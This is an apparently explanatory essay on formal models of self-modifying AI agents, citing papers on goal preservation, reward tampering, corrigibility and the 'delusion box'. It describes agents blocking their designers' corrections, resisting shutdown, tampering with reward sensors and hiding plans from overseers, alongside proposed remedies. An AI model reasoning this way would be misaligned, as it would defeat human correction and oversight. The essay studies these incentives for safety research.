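An example adapted from the paper shows how a good agent could install a terrible successor. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the permitted error ε be 0.01, and suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the first percept will be a red light. The agent installs a successor that acts perfectly unless it sees the red light, in which case it scores 0 instead of 1 at every step from then on. Discounted to the start, this failure would lose 9 of the possible 10. But the expected loss is only 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, which is within the permitted error. A perfect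 optimiser would have rejected the successor because it accepts no expected loss.

Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that optimise perfectly but have the wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. The table gives their bounds for the first two and the bound for imperfect choice, with examples for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

| Flaw | Upper bound on value lost | Example, out of 10 |
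|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε below the best, after t steps | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, about 1 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
| Utility per step wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |

An agent that discounts too heavily can lose much more. If it uses a factor of γ instead of the correct γ*, it may lose roughly (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k is the number of steps over which its own discounting halves the value of a reward. For example, an agent that uses 0.9 instead of 0.99 halves the value of a reward in about 6.6 steps. It is therefore indifferent between getting full reward only during the next 6.6 steps and getting full reward only after them. If it chooses the first, it loses about 87 out of a possible 100, measured with the correct factor.

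The losses from wrong knowledge, large or small, don't grow as the agent modifies itself. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still optimises that function perfectly, so Theorem 16 applies to it, and all its successors will optimise the same function. An agent that makes imperfect choices, however, may also choose its successor imperfectly, and the successor may do even worse.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this. The losses also look small to anyone who cares as little about the future as the discount factor implies. But designers often discount to make the calculation manageable, and they may care a great deal about step 67.

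An agent may also use a poor test to decide which changes are improvements. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies agents that modify themselves only when they can prove that the change will immediately raise their utility. Such a change might improve the agent's fit to the data it has seen. It might also enlarge the range of policies the agent can reach so much that a good fit to past data no longer gives any assurance about new data. The agent would then have damaged its ability to learn, even though its proof was correct.

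### The cost of a stable goal

If designers specify u₁ wrongly and try to change it, an agent that protects its utility function will resist. Everitt and colleagues list this as a problem with realistic agents.

Suppose the designers of the chess player decide that it should have been playing checkers, and will change its utility function at the end of this step. By its present standard, the changed agent will score 0.1 per step. The agent could use this turn to block the update, which would score 0 now but let it go on scoring 0.6 afterwards. A realistic agent compares:

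Block the update: 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

Play on: 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5

The agent blocks the update because its future self would play worse chess, which is also why it refused to set its utility function to 1. Its calculation doesn't include who is making the change or why, so it treats an honest correction the same as sabotage.

A realistic agent may undo other parts of its design. Designers sometimes make an agent explore unfamiliar acts more often than its utility function justifies, so that it keeps learning about the world. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a similar conflict in an agent meant to adopt more recent human values over time. If the agent evaluates its next act by the values of a single date, it may delete the instruction to update them.

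*The Veto Variable* (2026) applies these results to human override. It argues that an agent will treat the people who specify and enforce its goal as another part of the environment to shape, and that if they stand between the agent and its goal, it has a "formally derived" incentive to modify the process they run. This is true of the realistic chess player, for which blocking the update was the better act, but not of every agent that pursues a goal, because the incentive depends on how the agent predicts its own future.

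### Ignoring the correction in advance

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it rewards, which are computed by a program called the reward function. An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise the rewards it will receive, so it may gain by changing the reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) recommends that designers instead make the agent score every future it imagines with its current reward function. If R_k is the reward function at the present step k, and S_t is the state of the world at a later step t, the agent then maximises the sum of R_k(S_t) rather than the sum of R_t(S_t).

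The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a "Gödel machine", a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function.

An agent that scores the future this way no longer gains by switching to a reward function that always returns the maximum. But its reward function may still change, and its later acts will then serve a different goal. The agent can take such changes into account when it plans, like the realistic agent of 2016, or it can ignore them and plan as though its present reward function would govern all its later acts. Ignoring them means deliberately using the ignorant agent's calculation. In the checkers case, an agent that ignores such changes values blocking the update at 5.4 and playing on at 6, so it plays on and lets the designers correct it.

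Everitt and colleagues compare the designs in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

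| Agent | What it does | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present reward function and plans around changes | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and ignores changes | Passes the user, leaves the tiles alone | Diamonds |

The agent that ignores changes ends up with the right goal without ever trying to acquire it. It has no reason to walk around the user or to step on the tiles.

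Everitt and colleagues use diagrams of what can influence what to find out which designs remove the incentive to tamper. An agent has no reason to tamper with its future reward function to get more reward if no chain of influence runs from its act, through that function, to the rewards it is maximising. A chain shows only that the agent might have such a reason. For the agent that ignores changes to its reward function, the finding that it has no such reason depends on two assumptions. The first is that the reward function doesn't affect the world directly, as it would if people could read it and decide whether to cooperate. The second is that the present reward function scores states of the world, not future reward functions.

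For the agent that plans around changes, we need a third assumption, which is that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to see how the user reacts. If all three assumptions hold, the agent may want to preserve its reward function but won't want to change it.

An agent that anticipates changes to its goal will protect that goal from accidents and vandals, but also from its own designers. An agent that ignores possible changes will accept a correction, but it won't try to prevent accidental changes, and it can't prepare for a new goal. It may spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then push them out again after the user corrects it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

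A designer may also make this choice without noticing. Earlier analyses cited in the paper suggest that some versions of SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, naturally plan around changes to the agent's goal, while Q-learning ignores them. SARSA learns the value of an act from what the agent actually does next, which includes the effects of any such change, whereas Q-learning assumes that the best available act will follow.

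### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to keep the realistic agent's foresight without making it resist correction. AI researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it has no incentive to avoid changes to its goal made through approved channels. Hudson's method converts almost any goal into one that makes an agent corrigible.

To make the agent obedient, the designers first let it refuse any update without penalty, so that it never has to spend effort on blocking updates by other means. Then they change the reward. For each act, the agent receives the total it would have expected under its original goal if it had refused all updates, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them. The agent maximises only this immediate reward.

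The checkers case shows the effect, with δ = 0.1.

| Act | Value under the original goal | Reward after the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Play on and refuse the update | 6 | 6 |
| Play on and accept it | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Block the update channel, set to refuse | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Block the update channel, set to accept | 5.4 | 5.5 |

The conversion changes the agent's best act from playing on and refusing the update to playing on and accepting it. The agent still makes the best chess move, because it could refuse without playing worse and the rewards rank the moves in the same order as the original goal. Hudson proves that the converted goal is corrigible and does not reduce performance before the first update request. The proof assumes that the original goal gives no weight to which goal the agent has, and that the results of an act don't depend on the goal behind it.

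This agent's reward is itself an expectation, which the agent receives after it has chosen an act but before it carries the act out. The estimate depends only on the state of things at that moment, so the agent can't raise its reward by choosing an act that would change its goal or inflate its later estimates. Hudson proves that this removes the incentive to change the goal, even for some agents that have learned a distorted version of it in training.

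Hudson also proves that, when an agent has a rich enough range of acts, a goal that rewards it for how an act turns out cannot give this protection. Nor can such a goal let people interrupt the agent in the middle of an act. Goals that do either must be, in Hudson's terms, "non-consequentialist". The converted agent still considers consequences, since they determine the estimate, but it is rewarded for choosing an act with a high estimate, not for what happens next.

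Hudson tested the method in simple grid worlds. In one, the agent had to cross tiles that might send a shutdown signal through an approved or unapproved channel, and it could press buttons to disable the signals. The designers wanted it to disable only the unapproved ones. Agents trained with the conversion usually did so. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost never did, and neither did agents that received extra rewards for updates or were programmed always to accept them. In another test the agent picked fruit, and a large reward for updates worked about as well as the conversion. But agents trained with that reward often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised spot where they could trigger an update.

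The method has gaps. If the agent can block updates in some way without losing anything, it has no reason not to, so designers must make sure that it always loses something by interfering. The agent might also build a second agent that isn't corrigible. Hudson extends the method to penalise this, but the penalty covers only a known list of acts that create such agents. An agent that accepts every correction can still do serious damage before anyone corrects it.

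## An agent that can let its goal lapse

The realistic chess player keeps its goal because it foresees that a changed successor would play worse chess. Omohundro expected almost any advanced agent to do the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made goal preservation part of the "instrumental convergence thesis", the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means.

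Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that rationality requires the agent to keep it. On their view, an agent that drops a goal makes no mistake, because it never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. They call this the timing problem.

### Ronya's cake and Marian's wall

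Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a button will do it. Pressing the button is a suitable means to his end, however bad that end is.

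The timing problem concerns means-rationality alone. Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Anyone who holds both theses can't assume that a superintelligent agent will have good reasons for its ends. Assuming ends-rationality wouldn't help them either, because an agent that examines its ends may find a reason to drop those ends.

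Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to give up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's cake. She didn't fail at her goal on Monday night, because nobody offered her cake then, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal.

Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, but she doesn't press it. She spends the first day painting, as her goal requires. On the second day she no longer has the goal, so she stops. According to Southan and colleagues, Marian has not been means-irrational at any point.

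### Two readings of the requirement

Philosophers disagree about what means-rationality requires. On the narrow-scope reading, if you have an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, you are required to take that means. On the wide-scope reading, you are only required not to combine having the end, believing the means necessary and not intending to take it. You can meet this requirement by intending to take the means, giving up the end or giving up the belief.

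The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* uses the example of someone who intends to stay in power and believes this requires killing a rival. The narrow-scope reading seems to imply that this person ought to kill the rival. The wide-scope reading also allows them to give up power or revise the belief.

Ronya is coherent on the wide-scope reading, since it permits dropping an end. Marian is harder to defend because, throughout the first day, she wants the wall blue, believes that this depends on pressing the button and doesn't intend to press it. The wide-scope reading forbids that combination. She could have avoided it by dropping her goal immediately, but she kept the goal and let it lapse later. To defend her, Southan and colleagues must also claim that keeping a goal is not one of the means the goal requires.

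The encyclopedia also raises a problem for the wide-scope reading. If the ruler can't change either the intention or the belief, the only way to comply is to intend to kill the rival. An agent with an unalterable goal would similarly have to take the means. But such an agent keeps its goal because it can't do otherwise, which, as Southan has pointed out, has nothing to do with instrumental convergence.

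### The delay objection

Critics reply that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall blue, she knows it won't be blue unless she presses, and she doesn't press. Failing to take a means you know to be necessary is the standard case of means-irrationality.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure now that you will later lack the means to your goal. If Marian needs a second tin of paint and the shop is about to close for the week, she ought to buy the tin today. They make an exception when the means you will lack is the goal itself. An agent that abandons a goal can fail to achieve it only afterwards, when it no longer has that goal.

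One critic answered that what makes someone means-irrational is their decision, not their failure to achieve a goal. Suppose Marian doesn't bother to buy the second tin, but a neighbour gives her one. She finishes the wall, but her decision not to go to the shop was still irrational. If she buys the tin and a storm knocks the wall down, she fails without having been irrational. So the wall staying unfinished at a time when she no longer cares makes no difference to whether she was irrational.

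The reasoning behind the exception also seems to excuse too much. A father wants his children to inherit his house, and knows that they won't unless he signs a will. If he never signs it, the failure will come after his death, when he has no goals, so he will never fail to achieve a goal while he has it. Yet if signing has no downside for him and he still wants the children to have the house, leaving the will unsigned looks plainly irrational. The exception doesn't cover the father, because the means he lacks is a signed will, not the goal itself. But Southan and colleagues justify the exception by the timing of the failure, which is the same in both cases.

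A different objection targets the step from "irrational at no time" to "not irrational". *Instrumental Rationality and Proceeding Acceptably Over Time* discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, a writer may keep taking days off, none of which makes a difference on its own, and never finish a book. But the writer wants to finish the book throughout, whereas Marian's goal disappears halfway, so the view would need extending to cover her. The same essay uses Michael Bratman's phrase "brute shuffling" for switching between incompatible plans that seem equal or incomparable, abandoning each intention in turn. Someone who paints half a wall, then half a fence, then half a door may finish nothing, but will pass the test that Southan and colleagues propose if each goal lapses before the next day's work.

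### Which goal scores the future?

The dispute becomes clearer if we write down what an agent might be maximising. Let s_t be the state of the world at step t, V_0 the goal the agent has when it chooses, and V_t the goal it will have at step t. Two possible quantities are:

Present goal: E[Σ V_0(s_t)]

Goal held at the time: E[Σ V_t(s_t)]

An agent that maximises the sum of scores for its present goal follows the outcome rule. Suppose we score Marian's wall at the end of each of ten days, giving 1 if it matches the relevant goal and 0 otherwise. Days when she has no goal also score 0. If she keeps her goal, the wall will be blue from the end of the second day.

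| What Marian does | Scored by her present goal | Scored by the goal held at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the button and finishes | 9 | 9 |
| Lets the goal lapse and adopts no other | 0 | 0 |
| Switches at once to wanting the wall left as it is | 0 | 10 |

If an agent scores each day by the goal it holds that day, its best choice is an easy goal, as it was for the hedonistic agent that gave itself a constant utility function. Critics therefore suspected that Southan and colleagues had in mind either an agent that ignores the future or one that scores it by its later goals. Southan replied that the argument assumes neither, because it isn't about what satisfies an agent most. The argument is only that abandoning a goal doesn't dissatisfy anything, whether or not it satisfies anything.

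The table supports part of this reply. Letting the goal lapse scores 0 in both columns, so neither sum recommends it. Southan's measure is closer to a count of failures. One critic counted the times that someone would offer Ronya cake and she wouldn't eat it, and got none if she keeps her goal and one if she drops it. Southan counts none in either case, because if she drops the goal, the one she fails on Tuesday is no longer hers. On Southan's count, keeping the goal and dropping it are equally good, so means-rationality permits both.

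We can turn Southan's count into a utility function by assigning −1 to each outcome in which Ronya refuses cake while still wanting to eat it when offered, and 0 to every other outcome. An agent with this function can follow the outcome rule and be indifferent to losing its goal, because the goal is conditional on the agent still having it. Many ordinary desires are like this. A thirsty person wants a drink, but wouldn't mind if the thirst went away by itself. Ronya's fondness for cake may well be conditional too, which would explain why dropping it seems harmless. A paperclip maximiser's goal is not conditional, because its utility function assigns value to clips whether or not the agent will still care about them.

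Some critics thought the timing problem could arise only for extremely short-sighted agents. Suppose two acts each make 10 paperclips, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that cares only about the clips it makes at this step will be indifferent between the acts, while one that cares about all the clips it will ever make won't be. Southan denies that short-sightedness matters. The conditional version of Ronya's goal supports this, since she could plan years ahead and still not mind losing the goal.

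Southan and colleagues are therefore right that having a goal doesn't by itself commit an agent to keeping it. But an unconditional maximiser that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory has no such freedom when it makes a choice. Although the axioms allow its preferences to change overnight, its current preferences already cover tomorrow's outcomes. Other things being equal, it ranks outcomes in which it keeps its goal above those in which it doesn't.

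### Gandhi's pill

Writers on AI often illustrate goal preservation with Gandhi, who is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that he would kill some of them if he took it. He would be pleased with the results afterwards, but that doesn't make him any more willing to take the pill now.

Southan responds to such cases by arguing that someone who believes an act is wrong may have a moral reason not to become a person who will do it. Defenders of instrumental convergence can't rely on that reason, because they want their thesis to cover agents without moral beliefs. Nor can they rely on the agent's well-being. A person who makes their life worse by giving up a goal has made a mistake about their own interests, but an artificial agent may have no well-being to lose.

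However, an agent doesn't need morality or well-being to refuse such a pill. The paperclip maximiser would refuse one that made it want thumbtacks, for the same reason it would refuse to let someone break its machines. One critic gave the example of a pure egoist, who cares only about his own pleasure and wouldn't want to become more altruistic. Southan agreed that an egoist might want to stay an egoist, but doubted that having a final goal is in itself a reason to keep it. They disagree partly about the word "goal". The critics use it to mean something an agent cares about the way Gandhi cares about not killing, while Southan uses it for anything an agent pursues for its own sake, which could include much shallower aims.

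The refusal also depends on what else the pill does. Suppose another pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values. With probability 0.95 he would keep his values and save 1,000 people, and with probability 0.05 he would kill 5,000. An agent that cared only about the number of lives would take the pill, because it would expect to save a net 700 lives (0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 5,000). Gandhi might still refuse because he objects to killing and not just to deaths.

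### Gallow's random desires

We can describe the goals of Gandhi and the paperclip maximiser, but the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to hold even when we know nothing about an agent's goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* tests the thesis under that condition. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, represents her desires by a function that gives every possible world a number, and draws that function at random from all possible functions. For a given decision, we can then ask how likely her desires are to make each act rational.

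For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desire functions favour one and infinitely many favour the other, so the thesis must be about probabilities. Gallow calls an act weakly convergent if Sia is more likely to choose it than if she picked at random from the menu. By this test, Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her desires, towards acts that leave less to chance, and towards acts that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

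An example of our own shows how a bias towards keeping desires could arise. Tomorrow Sia will choose between two outcomes, whose values to her are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. If she keeps her desires, she will choose the better outcome, which is worth 2/3 on average. If she replaces them with new random ones, she is equally likely to choose either outcome, so her choice will be worth only 1/2 on average by her present desires. If keeping and replacing her desires also have different side effects, and the difference in their value to her is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, she will prefer to keep her desires with probability 7/12, or about 58%, and to replace them otherwise.

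Some decisions reverse the bias. Gallow describes a version of Sia who wants only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing either button makes her want to press only the other. If she has ten turns, she will alternate, starting with the left button, and press it five times. If she insisted on keeping her present goal, she could never press the left button.

### Goal changes that serve the present goal

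Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, collect more realistic cases, most of them based on Omohundro's point that an agent may gain by showing others a changed goal. They argue that an agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off as judged by its current one. This condition is usually met only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can observe at least part of its utility function.

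An agent that values paperclips can sometimes get more of them by changing its goal than by keeping the goal and changing only its behaviour. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain who has a scanner that reads utility functions, and who will destroy everything the agent values unless its utility function changes. Good behaviour won't satisfy the villain, because he responds to the function itself.

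Promises are a less fanciful example. Suppose Alice can be nice or mean to an agent that wants paperclips. The agent gets 10 clips if she is nice and 2 if she is mean, and it promises to spend 3 clips on a reward if she is nice. Once she has been nice, the agent does better by keeping all 10. Alice foresees this and is mean. If the agent visibly gives itself a strong aversion to breaking promises, Alice will be nice and the agent will end up with 7 clips instead of 2, so the change is worth 5 clips by its original goal.

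The same approach can deter blackmail. If potential blackmailers know that the agent hates giving in more than it hates any harm they could do, they have little reason to threaten it. But the agent would have to define blackmail, and Miller and colleagues ask how a demand for at least $80 of a shared $100 differs from a barista's refusal to hand over a latte for less than $3.95. Stubbornness can also backfire, because two agents that have both made themselves unable to accept less than $80 of the $100 will get nothing.

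An agent can even make use of its enemies. A paperclip maximiser that expects to face hostile agents could make itself hate green paperclips and let everyone know. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of having more paperclips of any colour.

In all these cases, the agent would do even better if others believed it had changed when it hadn't. They have reason to suspect a pretence and to demand evidence that is hard to fake. The agent might also change sincerely but hide a program that will later restore its old goal. Its changed self would then have a reason to find the program and delete it.

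A series of such changes can leave an agent working against its original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each giving half its weight to the other's goal because both expect to gain. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and will go to war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because cooperation would produce so many extra thumbtacks that the change looks worthwhile by their shared goal. The agent that originally wanted only paperclips now opposes them, although each change was an improvement by the goal it had at the time. It could have guarded against this at the start by making itself refuse any later change that was bad for paperclips, but its ally would then have had less reason to trust it.

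### What we can predict about agents

We should expect an agent to resist a change to its goal if it scores the whole future by its present goal, foresees the effects of the change and doesn't expect enough in return. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes the stronger claim that an agent fixated on maximising a utility function will never choose an act that it predicts will alter the function, but the cases of Miller and colleagues show that "never" is too strong. How much an agent can expect in return for changing its goal depends on its surroundings. According to Miller and colleagues, an agent much more powerful than any other would have little reason to change its goal, while one that had to compete with many equals for survival might give up almost all of it.

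The timing problem doesn't undermine this prediction, since Southan and colleagues discuss what rationality permits, not what agents will do. But it does mean we can't derive the prediction from rationality alone. We also need to know whether the agent wants its goal achieved even if it stops having that goal. Southan finds it plausible that AI systems will have goals they want to protect, but considers this a separate argument that depends on what the systems are like. Critics think such systems are likely because people generally care about things in this way, current AI systems seem to do so to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't.

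Even an agent with a reason to protect its goal may have better reasons to do something else. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about self-preservation, which may serve one of an agent's goals but not its goals as a whole. If Marian cares more about spending the second day with her sister than about the wall, leaving the button alone may best serve her present goals.

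## An agent that can control what its sensors report

An agent that keeps its goal and its program intact may still be able to change what it observes. The realistic chess player, for example, would refuse to rewrite its utility function, but it might tamper with the program that reports its wins. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment. One part of each action affects the environment, and the other is a short program that the box applies to the environment's output before it reaches the agent. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. If the agent programs it to show a winning chess position, the agent will see one whatever is on the board.

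The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers a reward. The term "wireheading" comes from a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the box an exact analogue of the rat's bar for agents that receive rewards, and a natural way to extend the idea to agents that don't. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "wireheading" only for interference with how rewards are computed or observed. It treats this as one kind of reward hacking, which also includes exploiting a reward function that works as built but captures the designer's aim poorly.

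### Four agents with a delusion box

Ring and Orseau compared four agents modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal learner. AIXI weighs every computable environment consistent with its history. The four agents differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it has the box show |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward, from 0 to 1, in its latest observation | A reward of 1 at every step |
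| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy its goal, which can happen only once | The shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | A series it can easily predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Having ruled out as many possible environments as it can by some distant step | Usually nothing |

The reward-seeking agent needs to falsify only the part of each observation that carries the reward, so it can leave the rest unchanged and remain well informed about the world. Ring and Orseau compare this agent to a drug user who keeps the ability to reason.

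The goal-seeking agent halves the value it places on success for each step of delay. Suppose three observations would satisfy its goal, but achieving the goal in the environment would take ten acts. Pursuing the goal in the environment is then worth at most 2⁻¹⁰, while using the box to produce those observations is worth at least p × 2⁻³, where p is the agent's credence that the box exists. The agent will use the box if p exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

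A prediction-seeking agent makes more mistakes in a complicated environment than in a simple one. It can learn that a box exists with fewer mistakes than it would need to learn how the whole environment works. Once it believes the box exists, it uses the box to replace its observations with something monotonous and stops making mistakes. The prediction-seeker therefore blinds itself to the world, as the goal-seeker generally does, while the reward-seeker does not.

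The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive. If it writes its own observations, they can't rule out any hypothesis about the environment beyond the box, so it does better to keep observing that environment. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent will not use the box consistently, and they present most of their results as informal arguments rather than proofs.

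### The reward-seeker's threshold

To find out when the reward-seeking agent will start using the box, let r be the average reward per step that it expects from honest behaviour if the box exists. If the agent programs the box, it gets 1 per step if the box is real and at least 0 if it isn't, so the value of trying the box is at least p, the probability the agent assigns to the box existing.

If the agent behaves honestly, it gets r on average if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The value of honesty is therefore at most:

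p · r + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 − p(1 − r)

The agent is sure to prefer the box when the lower bound on the box exceeds the upper bound on honesty:

p > 1 − p(1 − r)

p(2 − r) > 1

p > 1/(2 − r)

If honest behaviour earns 0.5 per step, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. If it earns 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91. An agent that explores can bring its credence in a real box as close to 1 as it likes, so it will eventually pass the threshold even when honest behaviour earns a high reward.

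The agent may start trying the box much sooner than these bounds suggest, because both are unfavourable to the box. Suppose honest behaviour earns 0.5 whether or not the box exists, and the agent loses nothing by programming a box that isn't there. Trying the box is then worth p + 0.5(1 − p), which is more than 0.5 whenever p, the agent's credence that the box exists, is above zero.

### Why the reward-seeker wants to survive

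With the box set to 1, the agent can't increase its reward, but it can lose it. Ring and Orseau next let the environment alter the agent's program. They examined a special case in which the program can only be the original reward-seeker or a "simpleton" that always performs the same act and has the box show a reward of 0. The reward-seeker can have the box alter its reward and still receive everything the environment sends, including the true reward.

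They compared the reward-seeker with a "survival agent", which gets utility 1 at every step at which its original program is intact and 0 at every other step. An optimal reward-seeker gets a reward of 1 from the box while its original program is intact, and less than 1 after it has become the simpleton. Its reward is therefore at the maximum exactly when its program is intact, so it ranks futures the same way as the survival agent and chooses the same acts.

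Suppose a reward-seeker plans 1,000 steps ahead, and at each step there is a 0.1% chance that someone will permanently replace its program with the simpleton. It can expect about 632 steps of full reward. Eliminating the risk would add about 368 more, and no other action would add any.

The proof of equivalence covers only an agent that already knows its environment, though Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to approach the same behaviour. The other agents have more mixed motives. A goal-seeker might try to use the box safely, perhaps by hiding or negotiating with whatever threatens it. A prediction-seeker needs information to avoid danger, but gathering it exposes the agent to observations it may fail to predict. The knowledge-seeker also needs to survive, but survival isn't enough, because an agent whose program is intact can still fail to learn anything.

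Yoshua Bengio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an agent that might later be able to tamper with its reward has a strong reason to preserve itself. It would also have a reason to hide its plans until it could stop people from switching it off or repairing the reward system. Their argument assumes an agent that maximises its total reward over a long future. An agent that cared only about its next reward would still use the box but would have no reason to protect itself afterwards.

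### The percept as the outcome

The reward-seeker follows the outcome rule, because it judges each future by its present credences and its present utility function. The outcome it values is the number that arrives at its sensor, and that number really is 1. The reward-seeker may look like JGWeissman's program, which chose a false belief that there were 1,000 paperclips, but it knows that the box produced the reward and doesn't deceive itself about anything it values.

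We could distinguish the two kinds of agent by offering them a choice. In one option, the agent receives a reward of 1 but will remember it as 0. In the other, it receives 0 but will remember it as 1. An agent that follows the outcome rule for rewards will choose the first, and one that follows the estimate rule will choose the second.

The designer's mistake was to define utility on the reward signal when they wanted the agent to win at chess. Changing how the agent deals with uncertainty would not solve this problem. Buchak's risk-averse agent would also choose the box once it was sure that the box worked, since the box guarantees the highest possible reward. Protecting the utility function from modification would not help either. Ring and Orseau point out that even Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when its present utility function supports the change, would use the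 box.

Ring and Orseau say that the three agents that use the box are interested "only in some inner value" and not in the environment. This is true in that they care about their percepts, which the box can supply. But utility based on percepts doesn't always lead to delusion. The knowledge-seeker's utility also depends on its history of acts and observations, yet it avoids the box because it learns little from percepts it has written itself. Delusion is a risk when an agent can manufacture the percepts that give it the highest utility.

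### Utility based on a model of the world

Hibbard's remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* is to have the agent learn a model of its environment and compute utility from the model's state. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and infers that they are reasonably happy. He would avoid a delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were.

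Write h for the agent's history of acts and observations, q for the model that best explains this history, and z for a possible sequence of hidden states in the model. The utility of the history is:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent gets utility 1 for each step on which it predicts the variable correctly. It can observe the variable through a sensor, but it can also make the sensor report anything. If it leaves the sensor alone, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it controls the sensor, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

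In another example, the agent must match a variable that it can never observe. Three variables usually cycle through seven configurations, but at each step the pattern has a 1% chance of being disrupted. The agent can see two of the variables and infer the third. It has to keep watching, or it would lose track of the cycle after a disruption.

The agent cannot inflate its estimate u(h) by overriding its sensor, because the history h includes the agent's own acts. If h shows that the agent has overridden the sensor, the calculation gives no weight to what the sensor shows. When the estimate takes the agent's acts into account in this way, the outcome rule and the estimate rule agree by the law of total expectation. Hibbard notes that an agent whose utility calculation ignored its acts could not account for its failure to observe the environment.

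Hibbard's agents protect their sensors only because they need the information. If an agent has completely learned a deterministic environment, it gains nothing from further observations and has no reason to keep its sensors accurate. The agent also needs a good model of its environment. Hibbard compares an agent without one to a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. He also relies on two small examples and does not prove a general result.

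### When is there no incentive for delusion?

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simple formal version of Hibbard's argument. They divide the state of the world into an inner state i, such as the position on a chess board, and a delusion d, which describes how the agent's sensor distorts the reward. Suppose the utility function depends only on i. The expected utility of an act a is then:

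Σ P(i, d | a) · U(i) = Σ P(i | a) · U(i)

The sum on the left covers every combination of i and d. Adding up the probabilities over d leaves only the probability of i, so the delusion doesn't affect the total. If two acts have the same effect on the chess board, they have the same value, whatever they do to the sensor. The agent therefore has no direct incentive to delude itself.

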